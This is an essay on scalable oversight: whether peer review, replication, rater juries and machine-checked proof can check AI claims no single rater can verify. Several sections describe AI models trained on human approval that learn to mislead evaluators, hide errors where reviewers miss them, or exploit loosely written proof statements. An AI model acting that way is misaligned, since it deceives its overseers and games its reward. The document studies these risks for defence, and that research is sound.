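# Human institutions as outside checks on AI factual claims that individual raters cannot verify

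## AI claims that no single rater can check

AI models that answer questions and write reports learn part of their behaviour from human judgment. A developer shows people some of a model's outputs, asks which ones are good or correct, and adjusts the model towards what they approved. A rater is anyone whom a developer pays or asks to judge a single output so that the judgment can train or evaluate the model. This process depends on raters being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. They cannot do this for some of what models now write, because checking it would take days or require rare expertise or unpublished evidence. A superhuman claim is a factual claim by an AI model that no single available person can confirm or refute with reasonable effort.

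Even before AI, hardly anyone could personally confirm what a chemistry journal printed or what a newspaper reported from abroad. Peer review, replication, journalism and courts exist partly to check such claims for other people, and more recently crowd fact-checking and prediction markets have begun to do the same. Whether these institutions could also serve as outside checks on AI models depends first on what goes wrong when a single rater tries to check a claim, and then on how often each institution catches errors.

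Suppose an environmental engineer asks an AI research tool for a survey of water filtration, and the report states, with a citation, that a certain membrane coating loses most of its effect within a year of field use. To confirm this, the engineer would have to read the cited study, find the other studies, work out which of them used comparable water, and decide whether the claim holds despite their disagreements. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking one such claim can take hours, and one report may contain hundreds. A rater with ten minutes will check something easier, such as whether the cited paper exists and whether the sentence sounds like something an engineer would write. A false sentence from a capable model passes that test about as easily as a true one, so the rater's approval is hardly evidence of whether the sentence is true.

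Even specialists can miss many false claims in their own field. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists, had them propose research questions in areas where they had published, and let them choose the AI-written reports they felt surest about judging. The researchers hid 143 test items with known answers among the reports' sentences. Of these, 120 were false, mostly genuine sentences with an error added. The specialists knew that hidden tests existed and that full pay depended on passing them, but they judged only 60.8% of the items correctly. Someone who rejected every item would have scored 84%. The specialists must have accepted more than a quarter of the false items, even if they misjudged every true one.

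Experts do not reliably agree with each other either. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of AI models on research-level mathematics, pairs of human graders gave a proof the same mark on a four-point scale in 56.2% of comparisons, though some graders were marking outside their own speciality. Sometimes the evidence a checker would need is missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research and found that 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs needed to repeat a particular run.

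### How a rating becomes a reward

Developers usually train a model on ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters score or compare the model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a rater would give. The developer then adjusts the first model over many rounds of trial and error so that its outputs get high predicted scores. These predicted scores are the reward signal, so the model is trained to raise a prediction of a rater's opinion.

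Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. R* is whether the output is actually correct. R-human is whether a rater with limited time considers it correct. R-train is the reward model's imitation of R-human, and the only one that training acts on directly. The three mostly move together when raters can check the answer. When a claim is beyond raters' ability to check, R-human can track R* only through surface signs such as fluency, citations and a confident tone, and a model can improve all of these without being right more often.

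Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, trace the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who used it to mean making good use of limited human attention. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it to mean supervising an AI system that may outperform its supervisors at the task. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading developer using such a protocol in production.

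*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which proposed dedicated bodies to judge AI statements, compared the human evaluator of a far more capable model to a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. If evaluators penalise whatever they cannot verify, they punish true claims along with false ones, and the model learns to say only what its raters already know or think. This loses much of the benefit of having a more capable model. If evaluators believe claims they cannot verify, the model gets the same reward for a falsehood as for a truth, so training does not encourage it to tell the truth about them. Most raters probably do something in between and approve unverifiable claims in proportion to how plausible they sound.

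### What happens to raters in experiments

Wen and colleagues measured how far approval and correctness diverge. They trained small language models with RLHF and asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five evaluators saw a long story and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers about the story was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The story task used two reward models, so there were three set-ups in all.

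After training, evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in every set-up, while correctness barely changed. On the story task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general-purpose one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. With the reward model built for the story task, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. They were choosing between two answers, so random guessing would have produced an error rate of 50%. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's output than on the original model's, so laziness does not explain the change. After training, faulty programs often passed all the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

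There are strong reasons to doubt these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report finding what they regard as major bugs in the code. In the story task, the training program cut each story from several thousand tokens (word fragments) to about 480, so the model usually could not know the right answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded. When they repaired one of the three set-ups, correctness rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen's side replied that they had withheld the story deliberately, because real raters don't have time to read long documents either.

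So the 2024 figures are probably a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does to a model. They may be more informative about the narrower case where the reward cannot depend on the truth because the evidence is never available during training. Superhuman claims are fairly close to this case, though a real model making one would at least have had access to the literature.

A newer experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), involved no training. The researchers asked 507 people to choose between two statements about obscure scientific developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The participants then read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic. In one condition, the model argued for a single statement, assigned to it whether or not it was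 true, which put participants in roughly the position of a rater who sees one confident answer. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, no better than guessing. When two copies of the model argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting points were low partly because the experimenters made sure that about half the participants began with a mistaken view of the topic. The result is encouraging for debate, although more than four in ten participants still chose the wrong statement.

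Letting raters look things up may not help them catch a model's errors. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told evaluators that a model was right most of the time but not always, gave them its answers and let them research online. The evaluators became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The same team reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results and concluded that some of its success came from people who already knew things the model did not. Someone who answers from their own knowledge where they have it and otherwise defers to the model will do better than either the model or an unaided human. This advantage disappears once the model knows everything that person knows, because they can then only defer to it.

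Raters can sometimes resist a persuasive AI, though. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at steering quiz takers towards wrong answers, but most quiz takers still avoided them. Presumably it helped that some of them knew something about the questions, which raters can't rely on when a claim is superhuman.

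### Adding more raters

An obvious remedy for one unreliable rater is several. The classic argument for it is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, from 1785. Let each rater be right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

With p = 0.7, this comes to 78.4%, and seven raters would reach 87.4%. As the group grows, the probability approaches 100%. But if p is below one half, every additional pair of raters makes the majority less likely to be right, and a large enough group is almost certainly wrong. If a persuasive model lowered each rater's accuracy to 40%, a majority of three would be right 35.2% of the time and a majority of seven 29.0%. A developer who responded to misleading outputs by hiring more such raters would make the majority more likely to be wrong.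 The 40% is close to the lowest accuracy that Wen and colleagues recorded, 41.5% (an error rate of 58.5%), though their training conditions probably exaggerate the effect.

This suggests raising individual accuracy above one half before taking a majority vote. The human results of Carro and colleagues fit that. After a debate, when single participants were already right more often than not, majority voting over small groups was 62.5% accurate, up from 43.1% for the same groups before the debate. Discussion among participants did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

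The other assumption, independence, is the one that real groups violate most. Raters share schooling, search engines and intuitions, and some claims are harder for everybody. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on half of the claims and 45% of the time on the rest. Their average is 70%, as before. But a majority vote of three raters does better than a single rater on the easy half, where there was little room to improve, and worse on the hard half. Overall, the majority is right 70.9% of the time, so most of the improvement expected from independent raters is lost, even though no rater copied another.

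Panels of AI judges make it possible to measure this, since one can collect thousands of votes cheaply. (As a substitute for human raters they have a weakness of their own, which is that larger models can mislead them too.) *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of a panel's averaged error as

(1/K) · ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ],

where K is the number of judges, ε the error rate of each and ρ the average correlation between the errors of any two. If ρ is 0, three judges cut the variance to a third. If ρ is 1, they leave it where it was. In between, the panel is worth K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent judges, so that at a correlation of 0.7 three judges are worth 1.25, and no number of them, however large, is worth more than 1.43.

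Correlations of that size occur in practice. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports values between 0.66 and 0.71 for juries drawn from one family of AI models and above 0.94 for juries from another. Predictions of the juries' accuracy that assumed independence had a median error of 8 or 9 percentage points, which fell to under one point after a correction for correlation. With a correlation of 0.7, the corrected formula predicts that three raters who are each right 70% of the time will produce a majority that is right 70.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% if they were independent. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. Human raters may be more varied than copies of a model, but it would be rash to assume they are varied enough to avoid this problem.

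### What gets past a check

Majority voting treats right and wrong answers alike. An institution that checks claims can accept a false one or reject a true one, and it helps to count these mistakes separately. The catch rate is the share of false claims that a check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that it flags. The share of accepted claims that are false depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of claims that were false before the check.

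If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, a check with a 30% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate lets through 70 false claims and 855 true ones, so 7.6% of the claims that pass (70 of 925) are false. The table compares this check with several ways of combining three such checks.

| Arrangement | False claims accepted (of 100) | True claims rejected (of 900) | False share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
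| No check | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| One check | 70 | 45 | 7.6% |
| Three independent checks, any one can reject | 34 | 128 | 4.3% |
| Three independent checks, two must agree to reject | 78 | 7 | 8.1% |
| Three checks with the same blind spots | 70 | 45 | 7.6% |

Three independent checks catch more false claims than one if any of them can reject a claim, but together they also reject 14% of the true claims. Requiring a majority to reject catches fewer false claims than a single check does, for the same reason that voting hurts raters who are right less than half the time. Each check catches fewer than half of the false claims, so two of them seldom catch the same one. If all three checks miss the same errors and raise the same false alarms, they work no better than one, yet all three still have to be run.

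When a weak check accepts a claim, the odds that the claim is true rise only a little. Acceptance multiplies them by (1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − catch rate), here 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36, so odds of 9 to 1 become roughly 12 to 1.

The base rate of bad claims can matter more than any of this. In the reports that Huang and colleagues studied, the literature contradicted or failed to support 27.0% of the test claims, excluding those with planted errors. They sampled important and risky claims, so the rate across all sentences would likely be lower. At a 27% rate, our 30% check would leave more than 21% of accepted claims unsupported. At the other extreme, *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, of which 99 are correct. It isn't safe to build on any of them without checking it first, because nobody knows which one is wrong. The same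 check would catch a bad paper about every third day and reject five good ones every day.

*EduPanel* (2026), a paper on an AI judge of teaching videos, offers one check on whether 30% and 5% are realistic. The experimenters planted errors in the AI judge's output and asked education experts to verify it. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They did not always act on the errors they caught. The experts revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI output contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct.

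A check's catch rate also depends on which errors it receives. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that training for human approval concentrates a model's remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Suppose that out of 100 claims, five contain a visible kind of error, which a reviewer catches half the time, and five contain a hidden kind, which the reviewer catches a tenth of the time. On average, the reviewer flags three of the ten false claims and misses seven. If training teaches the model to correct the visible errors, an average of 4.5 false claims get through. If it instead teaches the model to turn visible errors into hidden ones, an average of nine get through. The reviewer flags fewer errors than before in both cases, and the two look much the same to the reviewer. A catch rate measured on human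 mistakes could therefore be too optimistic for claims from a model trained for human approval.

### Comparing institutions as checks

Catch rate and false-alarm rate are the first things to establish about any institution that might stand in for the rater. Both are hard to measure because they require ground truth, a correct answer known independently of the opinion being tested. Without it, one can measure only whether an institution accepts a claim or whether its members agree, and neither establishes whether the claim is true. A planted-error test provides ground truth by inserting known errors and counting how many the checkers find, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

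Even a good verdict may come too late for the model that made the claim if it takes three years, and if verdicts are expensive, few claims will get one. Huang and colleagues needed over 400 hours of expert work to settle 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. The experts spent roughly two thirds of that time on a first pass, working unaided.

An institution is independent in one sense if its errors are unrelated to those of other checks, and in another if they are unrelated to the interests of whoever made the claim. The whole benefit of stacking checks depends on the first kind of independence. The second matters because a developer gains when a check approves its model's output, and may also be paying for the check.

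An institution's value as a check also depends on whether it can reverse its own mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and that physics recovered because later experiments and theory could overturn the consensus. They think this kind of correction works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology. Missing many errors on first reading is much less worrying if people keep finding them afterwards and someone then withdraws the verdict.

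Huang and colleagues' results suggest how much accuracy can improve when verdicts can be reversed. After their specialists had scored 60.8% alone, the researchers reopened the verdicts over three rounds. Whenever an AI fact-checker disagreed with a recorded verdict, it had to supply evidence, and a specialist decided whether the new argument was better than the old one. Accuracy on the hidden items rose to 90.9%. In response to the AI, specialists replaced a wrong verdict with a right one on 22.4% of the hidden items and a right one with a wrong one on 2.8%. The AI fact-checkers had no stake in the outcome and no training in persuading these particular judges, so the ratio might be worse with a model that had both. But the specialists were the same people throughout, and the difference was that the AI fact-checkers could challenge their verdicts and they had to answer.

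## Peer review, replication and machine-checked proof

Scientists mostly check each other's claims by reading them. Raters do the same, though scientific reviewers have more expertise and usually more time. Repeating the work is a stronger check but is much rarer. In mathematics, a computer can now check every step of a proof.

### What reviewers catch

In peer review, a journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who write reports on it, and the editor then accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* (Del Mar and Hoffmann, 2015) advises reviewers to read the manuscript quickly, then again in detail, and to sort its problems into major flaws, which the researchers must deal with before publication, and minor ones, which they may leave alone. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw, one that no rewriting could repair,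 should describe it and stop there.

Peer review leads to a decision about publication, which depends on more than correctness. Del Mar and Hoffmann cite a survey in which reviewers of medical trials ranked assessing the risk of bias among their most important tasks. Editors ranked it much lower and mainly wanted to know whether the reviewer recommended publication and whether the topic was important.

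The best-known planted-error test of peer review took place at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues recruited 607 of the journal's reviewers and sent them the same three trial reports, each with nine major and five minor errors of method added. On average, reviewers reported 2.58 of the major errors in the first report (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). They found about one in five of the minor errors, according to Houghton's *Keep calm and carry on* (2022).

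These figures may understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. But reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who did not. The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, which can invalidate the whole result. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

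Reviewers also differed considerably. Houghton gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors caught for the first paper. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, it would have been √(9 × 0.287 × 0.713), or about 1.36. The wider spread suggests that some reviewers are much more thorough than others, so how well a paper is checked depends on who reviews it.

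Journals usually use more than one reviewer. Three independent checks of this strength would catch 66% of errors, but three reviewers probably catch fewer, because the errors that one reviewer finds easily are mostly ones the others find too.

Reviewers have done no better with real papers, even though planted errors might be unusually hard to spot. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers of randomised trials identified only a fifth of the deficiencies in reporting.

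Training does not seem to change this much. Schroter's team gave some reviewers a workshop and others a self-teaching package, and both had only a slight effect. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled the randomised trials and found no improvement in the quality of reviewers' reports from training. A later review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

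Adding a reviewer who specialises in statistics looks more promising. Bruce and colleagues found that this raised the quality of the final manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations. However, the estimate comes from two small trials at one journal, and the score measures how fully a manuscript describes the research, not whether the research is right.

### How often reviewers agree

If two panels reach opposite verdicts on the same claim, at least one of them must be wrong. So if they disagree on 20% of claims, their average error rate is at least 10%, regardless of which verdicts are correct.

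In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested how consistently peer reviewers judge the same papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that two separate committees reviewed 882 submissions without knowing about the experiment. They disagreed on whether to accept 23.0% of them. If both committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

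Little of this disagreement seems to have been about mistakes. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless it turned out to have a fatal flaw. Of the 203 papers on which the committees disagreed, the organisers rejected four for that reason, and in two other cases the committees could not agree whether a flaw was fatal. The remaining disputes were presumably mostly about how interesting or substantial the work was. So a rejection is poor evidence of an error, and the 23% does not measure how often reviewers accept false claims.

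In an older experiment, from the early 1980s, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted papers under invented names to the journals that had already published them. According to *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine papers went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". At least one set of reviewers must have misjudged the papers rejected for such flaws.

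Discussion among reviewers raises agreement but may not improve their decisions. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference, reviewers' scores for the same paper move closer together after the researchers reply to criticism. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, simulated these changes without giving the simulated reviewers any new information about the papers. Agreement rose, but the selection got worse. In the 2025 version of the simulation, 57.7% of the chosen papers were among the best 32% by quality, down from 61.3%. "Quality" here means the judgment that a paper's reviewers share, so an error that all of them miss does not count against the paper. Real replies can also correct a reviewer's mistake, but the scores do not show when this happens. At NeurIPS, the two committees' average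 scores had a correlation of 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it, so discussion did little to bring separate groups towards the same answer.

It is less clear whether reviewing has become more arbitrary. In the model by Arbuzov and colleagues, a second set of reviewers would have accepted 56% of the papers accepted in 2023, but only 47% of those accepted in 2027. In *The Review Lottery*, Feilian Huang (2026) estimated from ICLR's records for 2017 to 2025 that two committees would disagree on 20 to 25% of papers. Disagreement appeared to rise over those years, but about two thirds of the rise came from changes in which papers were withdrawn before a decision.

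### AI reviewers

AI models now review papers too, and researchers have given them the same kind of test as the *BMJ* reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran eleven AI set-ups on them. The best, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents per paper. The worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30.

Pooling the output of all eleven systems raised the total to 93. If the systems had missed errors independently, together they would have missed fewer than one in 5,000. They missed seven in 100, which means that they tend to miss the same errors. All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system raised the issue. A reader can't find a missing sentence by checking it against the rest of the page, and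 has to know that it should be there.

The test did not measure false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence would have scored 100. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and nobody knows how many of the comments unrelated to the planted errors were right. Getting the 93% catch rate would mean sorting through the comments from all eleven systems, which total 3,641, or about 364 per paper, though many of these must overlap.

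A second benchmark did count false alarms, though that count needs careful interpretation. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve systems on 30 astrophysics and machine learning papers containing 357 planted errors. The highest catch rates were 70.6% in astrophysics, for the researchers' own tool SKEPTHICAL, and 81.1% in machine learning, for GPT-5.5 with long instructions. Given only a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught over 60% in both fields and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 12%. With the long instructions, Gemini caught 51% in machine learning. The catch rate of AI review therefore depends on the model and its instructions, even among leading models of the same year.

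Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every system on the papers without planted errors, and a panel of AI models, with some mechanical checks, judged the objections. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. This is a share of objections, whereas the false-alarm rate is a share of true claims. Suppose a reviewer makes 20 objections to each of 100 sound papers, and for each paper 19 are correct but trivial and one is false. Only 5% of the objections are false, yet every paper has received a false objection. SKEPTHICAL raised 106 objections to the 15 astrophysics papers, and about three were clearly false. That is impressive, but an editor can't infer from it how often the tool would reject a paper whose main claim is true. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, the panel judged 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in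 machine learning.

These catch rates of 70 or 80% are not directly comparable with the 30% of the *BMJ* reviewers, because the papers, the errors and the instructions all differed, and no human reviewed the same papers in these benchmarks. The AI models found nearly all of Litvak's first set of errors, so he made the errors harder until they no longer did. A year earlier, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) had planted errors that undermined a paper's central claims, and GPT-5, the best of five models, located 39.1% of them with ten guesses per paper. The higher rates since then are probably due partly to progress and partly to the choice of errors.

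Weaker models can be much worse than a human reviewer. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older models with downloadable weights on 145 planted errors. The models caught 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's statements. Their average scores ranged from 7.0 to 8.1 out of 10, including for papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected. Half of the reviews they wrote without seeing any figures still described figures.

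### Repeating the work

A reviewer can't tell from a careful description of an experiment whether the result was a fluke or whether somebody typed a number into the wrong column. To find out, someone has to redo at least part of the work. The largest recent attempt to do this is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the programme drew claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. The main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

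The programme separately tested three things that people often call by the same name. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other reasonable analyses of the same data also give that result. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the finding holds in new data.

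| Test | Data | Analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Same | Same | 54% of 143 papers reproduced precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Robustness | Same | Different | 74% of reanalyses of 100 studies reached the same conclusion |
| Replicability | New | Same question, similar method | 49% of 164 papers replicated |

Reproducing a result should be easy because it requires no new experiment, but a quarter of the papers that Miske and colleagues tested failed even when differences of up to 15% were allowed. The larger problem was getting the data. Of the 600 papers the team looked at, the original researchers had made data available for 144, or 24%. For another 38, the team found the original sources and could try to rebuild the dataset. Outsiders could not attempt to reproduce the other 418, about 70%. The Center for Open Science reports that 91% of papers reproduced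 at least approximately when the researchers had shared both data and code, against 38% when the team had to rebuild the dataset. Some of the failures in the second group probably reflect missing instructions rather than mistakes in the paper.

The robustness results show how much findings depend on analytical choices that readers never see. At least five analysts independently decided how to reanalyse each study. Three quarters of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Only 34% gave nearly the same size of effect.

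Tyner and colleagues counted a replication as successful when the new study found a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. By this standard, 49.3% of papers replicated. They also applied twelve other standards that researchers have proposed, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. "About half" is a reasonable summary, but the figure depends on the standard.

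### Why a failed replication does not prove a claim false

A replication may test something slightly different from the original study. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 experiment that used President Obama to study American political attitudes. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and it isn't obvious which of these tests the original claim. The replicators may also make mistakes.

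A replication can also fail by chance when the effect is real. SCORE's teams tried to rule this out by using large samples, and the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. But published effects tend to be too large, because journals prefer significant results and a study that overestimates an effect by chance is more likely to get one. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. If the true correlation were 0.10, a simple significance test on 545 observations, the median sample size in the replications, would miss it about 35% of the time.

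This makes a large difference to what the 49% means. Let t be the share of original claims that are true, in the sense that there is some effect in the stated direction, and let w be the probability that a replication detects a true effect. If there is no effect at all, a replication succeeds by luck 2.5% of the time. The expected success rate is then

t · w + (1 − t) · 0.025.

Setting this equal to 0.493 gives t = 48% if w is 99.6%, and t = 75% if w is 65%, so the same result is compatible with about half or three quarters of the claims being true. Even this is too simple, because in 9.7% of papers the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction, and chance alone would produce at most 2.5%. Some of the original papers must have had the direction wrong, or some replications must have been run under conditions where the effect really does reverse.

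A successful replication is not proof either. Replication can catch a chance result or a bookkeeping error in the original study, but it repeats any flaws in the design. If both studies use the same bad questionnaire, both may get the same misleading answer.

The three tests are also only weakly related to each other, as the Center for Open Science reports, so a paper that does well on one may do badly on another. This is a reason to use several tests, since checks are worth combining when their errors are unrelated, and it means that an easy test, such as rerunning the code, can't replace a demanding one, such as replication. SCORE selected 1,500 papers as eligible, started replications of 198 and finished 164, with a bias towards studies that were feasible to repeat. It began in 2019 and reported in 2026, between eight and seventeen years after the papers came out. An AI developer who needs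 a verdict on a model's claim next week cannot wait for this, but the accumulated results could help test faster methods, such as asking people to forecast which studies will replicate.

### Withdrawing bad papers

Checks after publication help only if readers learn the results. A journal formally withdraws a paper by retracting it, which means announcing that readers should no longer rely on it. Journals retract papers for serious error or misconduct but not normally for a failed replication, so most of the papers that failed in SCORE presumably remain in the literature with no notice of the failure.

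Retraction can take years even in clear cases. *The Lancet* published a paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism in 1998 and retracted it in 2010. When Houghton checked, other papers had cited it 643 times before the retraction and 820 times after. Many of the later ones no doubt cited it as an example of bad science. The most-cited retracted paper on Houghton's list, a 2013 article on diet and heart disease in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, had received 712 of its 2,623 citations since its retraction in 2018. The researchers had published a corrected analysis to replace it, so some readers may have cited the old version by mistake. But Houghton also describes research showing that people go on citing discredited findings as if they were sound, sometimes for decades.

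Many errors never lead to a retraction. Houghton cites a survey of cancer doctors in which 59% had noticed errors in published papers but only 13% had reported one. A third said they did not read published corrections. Another study he cites found that few fraudulent papers are fully and properly retracted even after exposure, partly because publishers do not print the retractions that others request. Editors and institutions seem to dislike retractions because they reflect badly on the people who approved the paper.

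An AI model that faithfully repeats the published literature will repeat some claims that specialists already know are wrong. A developer who used publication in a peer-reviewed journal as the test of truth would count those answers as correct.

### Proof checked by computer

Mathematics has a much stronger check. In a formal language such as Lean, every statement is an exact expression built from definitions, and a proof is another expression that must fit the statement according to fixed rules of logic. A small program called the kernel tests whether it does. Lean records any gap in the proof as an unproved assumption that anyone can list. The person or AI model that wrote the proof does not need to be reliable, because the proof counts only once the kernel has accepted it.

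On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on the proof with the company's AI model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without sleeping. The communities that develop Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day after several independent checks, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

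Human referees cannot always check a whole proof. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations. After about four years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not check all of it. Hales then led a project to write the proof in formal languages, which his team finished in 2014.

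The Riemann proof began as a superhuman claim, because no available person could have confirmed it by reading. People can confirm it now that the kernel has checked the proof, since they only have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a version of that statement that fits in a few lines. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. A specialist can read this in a minute and then trace the definition of the zeta function back through the library, and the work involved does not grow with the length of the proof.

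People still need to check that the formal statement matches the intended one, because small slips can change its meaning completely. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If someone left out the word "positive" when writing it in the proof assistant Lean, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would be a solution, and Lean's proof checker, the kernel, would correctly accept a proof that the statement is false. Lean's conventions can also cause mistakes. In its natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives 0. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so the kernel accepts a proof of a theorem that applies to nothing. People must also confirm that the proof does not rely on extra axioms.

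These traps matter more when training rewards an AI model for proofs that Lean accepts, because such training also rewards finding badly written statements that are easy to prove. It would be unwise to let the same model write both the statement and the proof without a person looking at the statement.

Lean catches close to 100% of false statements, judged as written. A false statement could pass only because of a fault in the kernel or the computer, and running a second, independently written kernel guards against much of that risk. A rejection is much less informative, because a correct argument with one missing step also fails. Most true theorems have no Lean proof because nobody has written one.

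The check also doesn't depend on the interests of whoever made the claim. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, but anyone with a large enough computer can run the kernel again. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, did so and also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines that appeared five days after the first.

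A kernel would not have caught a misleading claim made a year earlier about GPT-5. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom publicly called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The website lists a problem as open when Bloom does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published. Weil deleted the post.

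If someone had translated those published proofs into Lean, the kernel would presumably have accepted them. The false part was "previously unsolved", which is a claim about the mathematical literature and not about numbers. Bloom could correct it within days because the claim was public and specific, and because it rested on a label whose meaning Bloom knew better than anyone. (AI models have since solved problems that really were open, the Riemann hypothesis among them.)

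### Claims about the world

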